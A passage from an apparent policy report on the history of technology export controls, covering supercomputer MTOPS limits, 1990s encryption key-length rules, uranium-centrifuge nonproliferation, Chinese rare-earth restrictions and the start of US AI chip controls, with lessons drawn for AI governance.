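GAO found that computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS failed that test. According to its companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and none of them reported losing a sale in a tier 3 country to a foreign competitor. Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's best confirmed machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000.

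The Commerce Department answered that foreign availability was a Cold War idea and that the relevant measure was worldwide availability, including American machines that dealers resold. It also denied that computers were a "choke point" for military production. The two agencies were partly addressing different questions. GAO was right that a united group of suppliers still controlled new machines, but Commerce was right that this control does little good once there are thousands of second-hand ones. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency noted that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

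Officials sometimes relaxed the limits before they had to. They justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit of 2002 by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The others planned theirs for 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one.

### What the computer limits achieved

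The limits probably delayed access to computers of any given speed only briefly. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, and perhaps after one year for some workstations, so one to two years is a reasonable estimate for mid-range machines. The delay was longer for the few systems costing more than $10 million, because their makers knew every customer and had to help run the machines. Nobody measured the effect on a particular weapons programme.

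Buyers weakened the controls most by switching to ordinary chips and clusters, but some also evaded them. In 1996 and 1997 a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained IBM computers, for which an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a civilian computing centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer went through a Hong Kong distributor to a Chinese military institute and came back to the United States in November 1997. The controls also encouraged countries to develop their own computers. After India had to accept safeguards that barred its scientists from using an imported Cray, its engineers built their own supercomputer, the Param, though with Western chips.

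Oversight was weak from the start and weakened further as the limits rose. The number of licences per year fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Congress then required exporters to give ten days' notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 machines, including 1,924 for China, and only 141 of the total needed a licence. Inspectors were supposed to visit the machines afterwards, but China allowed no visits until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700. Inspectors who did visit could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating.

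In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, agreed to drop MTOPS. The United States switched on 24 April 2006 to adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The new measure served the same export control purpose as the old formula, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, the type in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 otherwise, so it treats machines built from ordinary chips more leniently. The limit was still a fixed threshold based on hardware speed, like the compute thresholds in today's AI laws, and officials still had to move it as hardware improved.

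### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the work. Until the end of 1996, US law classed most encryption products as munitions. The State Department licensed exports with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1992 the government agreed with software companies to quickly approve exports of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits.

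A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was already too few to be secure. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and two larger computers to find the key to a connection made with the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. By 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, had cut the time for a 40-bit key to three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine could test about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

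The agencies had a serious case for limiting encryption exports. The NSA relied on intercepted messages for intelligence, and the FBI relied on wiretaps in criminal investigations. The limits could be useful without stopping every determined spy, because most people keep whatever security comes with their software. If Netscape and Microsoft shipped weak keys abroad, a large share of the world's traffic would stay readable even though stronger programs existed.

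### PGP and the right to publish code

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which they released outside the United States in 1992. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

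The rules treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but refused to let him export a disk holding the source code printed in the book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company used this difference to export PGP. It printed the program's source code as books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

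Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, challenging the rules on the ground that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996, and later ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it let officials block publication without a firm deadline or prompt court review. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Bernstein by two votes to one.

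That ruling never became binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. After the government changed its rules, the court sent the case back to Patel. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit decided a similar suit by a law professor, Peter Junger. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts must also weigh the government's interest in regulating what the code does. Publishers of open-weight AI models could claim the same qualified protection, though weights are much harder than source code to describe as writing for human readers.

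### Foreign products and the end of the limits

In 1996 a National Research Council committee, many of whose members had seen classified evidence, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The report concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the government should relax the export limits step by step without abolishing them. It recommended making 56-bit products easy to export immediately. It found that the controls had worked reasonably well for hardware, but that software crossed borders too easily.

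By then the government was trying to oversee the use of strong encryption instead of denying access to it. In 1993 it had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies held a copy of each key, but hardly anyone bought it. From the end of 1996 the government let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", a way for police with legal authority to obtain the key. Under a separate deal, Lotus sold its Notes software abroad with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had to break only 40. Foreign customers had little reason to choose products that the American government could open more easily than anyone else.

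Foreign buyers also had alternatives to American encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and the paper judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Eric Young in Australia had written SSLeay, a free library of encryption code for websites that became the basis of OpenSSL. Another Australian program restored full-strength encryption to export copies of Netscape's browser.

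Foreign alternatives were available for encryption in a way they had not been for computers. But the count is weak evidence of use, since it could include a company whose product few people bought. Until the late 1990s the agencies could fairly reply that the programs most people used came from the United States.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over licensing, let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Exports to seven countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism remained banned, and many sales of specialised products to foreign governments still needed a licence. Anyone could post encryption source code online after emailing the department the code's web address.

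### What the agencies gained

How long the export limits delayed access to strong encryption depended on the user. Anyone who knew where to look could get it from the early 1990s. Ordinary web users abroad waited about five years longer than Americans, who could get 128-bit browsers from 1995, although the government made exceptions for banking from 1997. The NSA has not published what it read in those years, so outsiders cannot say how much the delay helped it, but it did at least give the agency time to find other ways to access communications.

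People began getting around the encryption controls within days of PGP's release, and foreign substitutes spread as more software was written abroad. American companies, which feared losing customers abroad, then cited the foreign products in political arguments against the controls. Developing a domestic replacement took little more than a few skilled programmers and published mathematics, so supply could expand at almost no cost. That is the most important difference from computers, for which even determined governments still depended on foreign chips.

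After 2000, the agencies still oversaw encryption products, but this did not let officials read what people encrypted. Technical reviews continued, and developers of open-source encryption had to notify the government, which dropped this requirement in 2021 for code using standard methods.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

American websites had to serve foreign visitors whose browsers had only export-grade encryption, so the sites' software supported weak settings as well as strong ones. Many operators never turned the weak settings off. The browser and server agree on which encryption to use at the start of a secure connection, and an attacker between them could interfere with this step.

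In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. It made a server offer a 512-bit RSA key, the size allowed for export, and flaws in several browsers made them accept it. RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys discussed above, and anyone could break a 512-bit one in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Servers often reused the same key for many connections. Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. After a week of preparation they could break individual connections in about a minute. Most vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit parameters, so that week's work exposed about 7 percent of the million most popular websites. In 2016 another team used leftover 40-bit encryption in an attack called DROWN, which threatened about a third of all secure web servers.

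## Controls on uranium-enrichment centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a physical machine, which should make it easier to control than encryption software. It spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so a country can build one for peaceful reasons and later use it for weapons. Since 1960 supplier governments have tried to keep the technology from other countries, while international inspectors have monitored many of the countries that acquired it anyway.

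### Suppliers and inspectors

The first controls relied on secrecy. In 1960, according to documents from the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked Western European allies to put their centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. The allies agreed, but the United States had already published much of the basic information, and within a decade nine countries had successful programmes.

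Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can monitor the material involved. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna to agree on which equipment the rule covered. Their group became the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger. India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that technology sold for peaceful use could end up in a weapons programme. In response, suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975. In 1992, after Iraq's secret programme came to light, the group added guidelines on dual-use goods. Like CoCom, both bodies leave enforcement to each member's own export laws.

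The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a separate system called safeguards. Its inspectors track a country's nuclear material and use seals, cameras and visits to check that none goes missing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA does not enforce export controls. A country that builds its own centrifuges escapes the suppliers' controls, but if it belongs to the NPT, it still has to declare its plant and its uranium.

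### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, Australia, China and Pakistan. Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Kemp's companion chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), seventeen of the twenty countries began with simple machines that export controls could not effectively restrict, and fourteen developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons.

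| Programme | Technical staff | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, from 1960 | Never more than 15 each | About 15 months to a design ready for mass production |
| Australia, from 1965 | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years to a working group of machines |
| Average of unaided programmes with known dates | Not given | 25 months, give or take 11, to a design ready for mass production |

Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because centrifuge designs had changed little while most countries' ordinary engineering skills had kept improving. Supply controls alone therefore cannot stop a determined state, and Kemp recommends addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, mainly insecurity and the desire for status.

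The averages measure the time to develop a centrifuge, not to build a plant or a bomb. They come from programmes that succeeded, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, and many of those countries already had strong engineers. Kemp goes further by applying the averages to nearly every country today, and supports this with formerly secret US and British government studies and the argument that a new programme would have better tools and more published information than the old ones did.

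Supplier policy also gave countries reasons to want centrifuges. The United States and others tried to keep plutonium, the other bomb material, out of reach by promoting reactors that produce it slowly. Those reactors need enriched uranium, which in the 1960s only the major nuclear powers could sell. In 1973 the United States, fearing it could not meet demand, briefly stopped taking orders. This strengthened the case for national enrichment plants, much as the economic model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger predicts when countries fear losing a supplier. Weapons programmes also substituted uranium for plutonium as the plutonium route became harder.

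### The Khan network

In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs and information about suppliers for Pakistan's weapons programme. Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and offered it to Iraq and Syria. Engineers and businesses in several Western countries, especially Germany, helped with the trade, which export controls did not prevent.

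The network helped its customers less than its reputation suggests. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* reports that the stolen plans were incomplete and described a difficult design that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had already abandoned. They also lacked the original engineers' practical know-how. Pakistan took about six years to complete its centrifuge, while programmes that worked from a simpler design of their own took two years on average. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems.

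Buying from Khan also exposed the buyers to detection. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They had infiltrated his network so thoroughly that in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to the German-owned ship BBC China and had it intercepted. Libya, which had hidden its programme for about 16 years, then gave it up in return for relief from sanctions and better relations with the West. Montgomery argues that, on balance, Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

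That conclusion fits Libya better than North Korea, which chose a better design from Khan's stock and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward. Western governments also did not always know where to look. At a Wilson Center event, the analyst Jeffrey Lewis said Khan's customers were discovered late because most Western experts considered centrifuges too complex until the mid-1990s.

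### How much time the controls gained

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference abstract, states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, better controls could have stopped them. Kemp replies in his chapter that Pakistan and Iran had started their own programmes before they received help, and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. The two sources disagree about whether these governments had to buy abroad or did so because it looked quicker. Montgomery thinks they wanted a shortcut and doubted their own industry, which leaves open whether that doubt was justified.

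Iraq is the best evidence that foreign supply could matter. In 1987 Iraq bought a stake in a German company, H+H Metalform, which then supplied its centrifuge programme with equipment, components and experts, according to ExportControls.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. Kemp names Iraq and South Africa as the only countries where foreign help was good enough, and came early enough, to speed up a useful programme. Stricter German enforcement would probably have delayed Iraq's programme.

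Later nuclear weapons projects have also done worse than early ones, even though the technology has become easier. Every dedicated project that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average, while later projects have been slower and have failed more often. Export controls may be part of the reason, but so may weaknesses in the governments that started the later projects. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

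The delay therefore depended on the country. Controls probably added little to the roughly two years that development took anyway in a country with competent engineers and a government that could manage a research programme. Pakistan took about four years longer than average, although the direct cause was a poor choice of design. Libya never succeeded. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp also accepts that controls still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other ways to make bomb material.

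Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees with Kemp but gives more credit to existing politics. His *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* counts only nine countries known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. North Korea is a counterexample, since it began its secret work while a member and now has nuclear weapons. Still, most countries that learned to enrich uranium never built a bomb. Kemp suggests that they are content to have the option and value their economic and security ties more than a weapon.

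### What inspectors can still see

Once a country has centrifuges, inspectors can still check the uranium entering and leaving a declared plant, its enrichment level, and whether anyone has changed the equipment. They also test surface samples for traces of undeclared work and check satellite images for new buildings. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice. Governments that accept it must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, so a purchase abroad can alert inspectors to a plant they have not seen.

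In Brazil, oversight began after denial had failed. The country's centrifuge programme started in 1979 and had a military purpose. In December 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement with the IAEA and their own joint agency, and both agencies have inspected the two countries' nuclear material ever since. Brazil still enriches uranium and has no nuclear weapons.

Inspections are much less effective against undeclared plants. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later, from Russia. China's programme remained in doubt for almost two decades. Kemp explains that centrifuge plants, unlike reactors, give off little that can be detected from a distance, and that a country that makes everything at home leaves no purchases to trace. Montgomery is more hopeful, because heat from the building probably revealed a secret North Korean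 plant at Kangson. Even at a declared plant, inspection can warn of a violation but not prevent it, since a government that decides to break its promises could quickly begin making weapons material.

Iran shows that inspection can last for decades and still end. Inspectors visited its enrichment plants for more than twenty years after the world learned of them. Under a 2015 agreement they also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, until Iran reduced their access in 2021, three years after the United States had left the agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. Its stock of highly enriched uranium,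 some of it close to weapons grade, is unaccounted for. In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

Inspectors also lost track of a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and they planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Its head, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador responds that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from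 Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Whoever is right, the attempt to end Iran's enrichment by force left outsiders knowing less about the uranium it already had.

### Comparisons with AI

Researchers often cite the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI, including in proposals to track and inspect AI chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes a shift towards hardware, because chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. It cites Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, but only if governments focus on what they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions early.

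The comparison is weakest after training. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear counterpart. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but would have no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do. An agency that copied the IAEA's structure without solving this problem would lack the knowledge its authority depends on.

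AI inspectors might therefore need more intrusive access than counting chips requires. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies nuclear, chemical and biological agreements as well as export controls, suggests on-site inspections and access to code and data centres, but predicts that governments will tolerate these measures only if they see the danger as serious. NPT members accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and some scholars have examined that bargain as a model for AI.

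Any such agency would also depend on the consent of the countries it inspects, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says of the IAEA. The paper adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, and that AI is developing too fast to allow a similar wait.

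## China's restrictions on rare earths, 2010–2026

Western governments imposed most of the restrictions in the earlier cases, but it was China that restricted rare earth exports, in 2010 and again in 2025. China needed no allies because it mined 98 percent of the world's output in 2009. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts, lasers and lamps. Prices, patents and trade flows are mostly public, so economists can measure how the rest of the world responded.

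### From ore to magnet

Despite the name, most rare earths are fairly common. They occur mixed in the same ores and are so alike chemically that separating them takes long, costly and often toxic processing. Refiners turn the separated oxides into metal, which manufacturers alloy and shape into magnets. Magnets account for about 95 percent of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest ones contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. Dysprosium and terbium are "heavy" rare earths, which are scarcer than the light ones.

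The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy supply. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* gives these figures for the four magnet metals:

| Stage | China's share of output, 2024 | Planned output outside China by 2035, thousand tonnes | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing sites could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | Over 50 | About 50% |
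| Refining | 91% | Under 40 | About 25% |
| Magnets | 94% | About 18 | Well below 20% |

China made only about half of the world's magnets of this kind in 2005. Since then, other countries' share of magnet production has fallen, while their share of rare earth mining has risen.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

China had been cutting its rare earth export quota by around 12 percent a year. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, saying it wanted to curb illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku islands, which both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped.

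The evidence for an embargo is fairly strong, although Beijing denied one and Japanese customs data show no obvious pattern of falling arrivals. In a Japanese government survey that September, all 31 companies that traded in rare earths reported obstacles, according to ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. The normal trade is so small that smugglers could have covered much of the gap with part of one ship's cargo. Shipments resumed on 29 October without any official acknowledgment, according to the Carnegie Council. Japan had released the captain weeks earlier but conceded nothing on the islands.

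Prices kept climbing because the quota applied to every foreign buyer. At their peak in 2011, terbium and europium cost about ten times as much as before the cut, and cerium about 45 times. If the quota removed 72 percent of supply, the supply model from the first section implies that the elasticities of demand and outside supply summed to between 0.33 and 0.55, below the 0.6 assumed in the most rigid row of that section's table. This is a crude check because hoarding inflated the prices and smuggling softened the cut, but neither buyers nor rival mines could adjust much in the first year.

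Prices stayed high for about five years. The United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization in 2012. A panel rejected China's defence that it was conserving an exhaustible resource, and China dropped its export quotas in 2015.

### Why the pressure faded

New mines came slowly. The Australian company Lynas began producing light rare earths in Malaysia in 2013, at a plant the government had approved in 2007, before the crisis. In California, Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine and then went bankrupt. The mine resumed work in 2018 under a new owner, with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder.

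Companies that used rare earths responded to the restrictions faster than miners did. Carmakers and electronics companies announced plans for products with fewer rare earths as early as 2010, and Hitachi Metals cut the dysprosium in its motor magnets. Companies also built up stocks. One Japanese firm, Santoku, held a year's supply of magnet waste for recycling, and its customers asked it to hold two years' supply instead of drawing it down. The IEA credits Japan's policies with cutting the country's total demand for rare earths by 30 percent from the 2010 level. Part of any such fall would have happened without the policies, since LED lamps were replacing fluorescent ones that used yttrium.

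Japan also changed its suppliers. Its state resources agency, Jogmec, rescued Lynas from collapse and invested in other producers. Quartz reported that China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from over 90 percent to 58 percent within a decade.

China could not enforce the stoppage evenly because customs houses applied it differently. Prices returned to normal mainly because China relaxed its own restrictions, which restored supply, and because users had learned to manage with less, which reduced demand. Foreign mines played a smaller part.

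### Inventing around the shortage

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) measured that learning in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. They calculated each manufacturing industry's dependence on five rare earths, including those in the parts it bought, and gave more weight to elements that chemists found hard to replace. Using data from 2002 to 2018, they compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. To track innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents mentioning rare earths and used GPT-4 to match them to industries and identify the patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them.

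Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after the shock, and its annual export growth was 0.35 percentage points higher. Exposed industries in China, where rare earths stayed plentiful, showed no significant change on either measure. One of the patents came from the Korean company Daesung Electric, which designed a position sensor without rare-earth magnets and gave the price rise as its reason.

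Growth in electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare-earth magnets, could also explain the surge. Alfaro and colleagues account for each industry's overall patenting, its subsidies and foreign demand. They also note that the surge disappeared after 2015, when the restrictions ended but the green transition continued. Their method compares industries with one another, so it cannot show that exposed industries did better than they would have without the restrictions. The effect on American exports alone is too small to distinguish from zero.

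They also estimated the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour, which was below 1 in eight of twelve manufacturing industries. It ranged from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles. A value below 1 means labour is a poor substitute for rare earths, so a shortage is costly at first. Over a longer period, it also steers research toward methods that save rare earths, because these are most profitable when other inputs can't replace them. The difficulty of substitution can therefore make a control effective at first and weaken it later.

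Alfaro and colleagues put these estimates into a model of world trade in which an export tax makes rare earths three times as expensive abroad as in China. With fixed technology, other regions lose 0.04 to 0.08 percent of GDP. When inventors respond, those regions lose only 0.01 to 0.03 percent, and China's gain shrinks from about 0.15 percent to 0.06 percent. The model takes the strength of the innovation response from the patent results, so it does not independently confirm them. It also treats the control as a price increase, whereas a buyer who is refused a licence may be unable to buy rare earths at any price.

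### Licences in place of quotas

In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants. China then granted enough licences for exports to recover.

In October 2025 China added five more elements to its restrictions, along with processing equipment and technology. It also announced that foreign-made parts would need a Chinese licence if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long used this kind of rule on semiconductors. The IEA estimated that full enforcement would put at risk $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China.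 This figure is the value of the goods exposed, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

China suspended the October measures for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing requirements remain in force. American officials had said that general licences would in effect end these requirements, but the US Geological Survey's *Yttrium* (2026) reports that only selected exporters had received general licences by December 2025.

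Japan has fared worse. China tightened exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82 percent in the first half of the year, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). Japan's overall dependence on Chinese rare earths had fallen, which hid how much it still relied on China for dysprosium.

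### Why fifteen years of warning did not help more

The end of the 2010 restrictions removed much of the reason to prepare for new ones. New mines had to sell at ordinary prices again, patenting slowed, and demand for the magnet metals doubled after 2015. Chinese magnets remained cheap and plentiful until China began requiring export licences for them.

The 2025 controls also applied to a narrower part of the supply chain. Johnston (2026) found in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that all the terbium the United States imported from 2021 to 2024 came from China. Because the licences covered finished magnets as well as metals, buyers could not avoid them by buying magnets instead.

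Carmakers could easily have paid higher prices for rare earths, but there were few other factories to buy from. According to the IEA, rare earths make up about 40 percent of a magnet's cost but less than 1 percent of a car's value, and tripling their price would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold rise would add less than half a percent.

Building those factories takes equipment and experience that are also concentrated in China. Makers of high-performance magnets often spread a heavy rare earth along the boundaries between the magnet's grains, a heavily patented process. Only one company outside China sells equipment for it, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Lead times for refining and magnet equipment can be several years. China's October 2025 rules also covered processing equipment, so enforcing them would slow the building of replacement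 factories.

### What replacement costs

The IEA estimates that refineries outside China cost from 20 percent to over 150 percent more to build than those in China, and about 50 percent more to run. Along with the valuable magnet metals, they produce large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little. The IEA also estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years, with nearly half going to refining and about a third to magnets.

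Advanced economies committed around $65 billion of public money to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but they have spent far less than they promised. For heavy rare earths, the US government lent $150 million for a separation plant at Mountain Pass and approved a $465 million loan for a mine in Brazil. At least five American companies were developing heavy rare-earth refining in 2025, but none had sustained commercial production.

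A stockpile would be much cheaper. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of around $200 million. A stockpile would not replace Chinese supply, but it would have met carmakers' needs through the spring of 2025.

### Leverage over chips

The rare-earth dispute is partly a response to American controls on AI chips, and China has also restricted other materials that chipmakers need. In late 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended most of that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, but it still forbids sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. In early 2026, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium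 nearly three times as much. The suspended rule on foreign-made parts would also affect the semiconductor and data-centre industries.

China has openly linked its licences to other countries' controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it would keep processing rare-earth licences for Europe and hoped Europe would help in return with dual-use licences for Chinese buyers.

It is harder to tell how much this has changed American chip policy, because the two governments have negotiated tariffs and export controls together. But a government that restricts chips has to expect China to retaliate by restricting magnets and gallium, so how long chip controls can last depends partly on how soon that government's own industries can do without Chinese materials. Global Rift interprets the two-month extension as a reminder that China can switch its controls back on. A Chinese government researcher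 quoted by Global Times called the similar extension for gallium and germanium a sign of goodwill. Both interpretations can be true, because leaving the controls off also gives customers less reason to build alternatives.

### How long control lasted at each stage

Mining outside China expanded in response within about a decade. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, puts China's share of mine output at about 69 percent in 2025, down from 98 percent in 2009. This drop overstates the shift away from China, because about a quarter of the output outside China came from countries such as Burma and Thailand. Johnston estimates their production from China's import records, so that ore went to Chinese refineries.

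Refining outside China responded much later than mining. In 2021 the United States mined 42,400 tonnes of rare earths but made only 120 tonnes of refined compounds and metals, rising to 8,900 tonnes in 2025. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, also reports that refining is growing outside China on a small scale. In the supply model, the elasticity of outside supply was near zero at every stage for the first two or three years. It then rose for mining and, after more than a decade, began to rise for light rare-earth refining, but it has barely changed for heavy rare earths and magnets.

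The delay the controls caused also depends on the stage of the supply chain. The 2010 stoppage lasted about five weeks and the high prices about five years, with little lasting harm to foreign industry. China still controls magnets sixteen years after the stoppage exposed the risk, and on the IEA's projections it will do so well into the 2030s unless investment rises a great deal. Substitution did the most to weaken the first round of controls, though smuggling and other countries' development of their own mines also helped. In 2025, shortages eased mainly because Beijing granted licences.

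Licensing also gave China more information about its customers, because officials review each sale, whereas a quota limits only the total exported. The October rule would have extended that scrutiny to factories abroad. China used these controls for trade bargaining, but the licensing office could attach other conditions to sales, and buyers would find them hardest to escape at the magnet stage. China has less complete information about its own mining, since its official figure leaves out undocumented production. US trade statistics, meanwhile, have no separate codes for individual heavy rare earths, so Johnston had to estimate imports from shipping records.

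## US controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and provoked some of China's restrictions on minerals. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and the US government also applies its rules to foreign factories that use American technology. The United States has used this position to keep the fastest chips out of China while selling them almost everywhere else. It has revised its rules several times, changing which chips it withholds and from whom.

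### Where the rules drew the line

The 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted chips based on their computing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. The measure of computing speed, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and the Bureau normally refused licences for China. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. The company then made the A800 and H800 for China, which computed as fast but had slower links.

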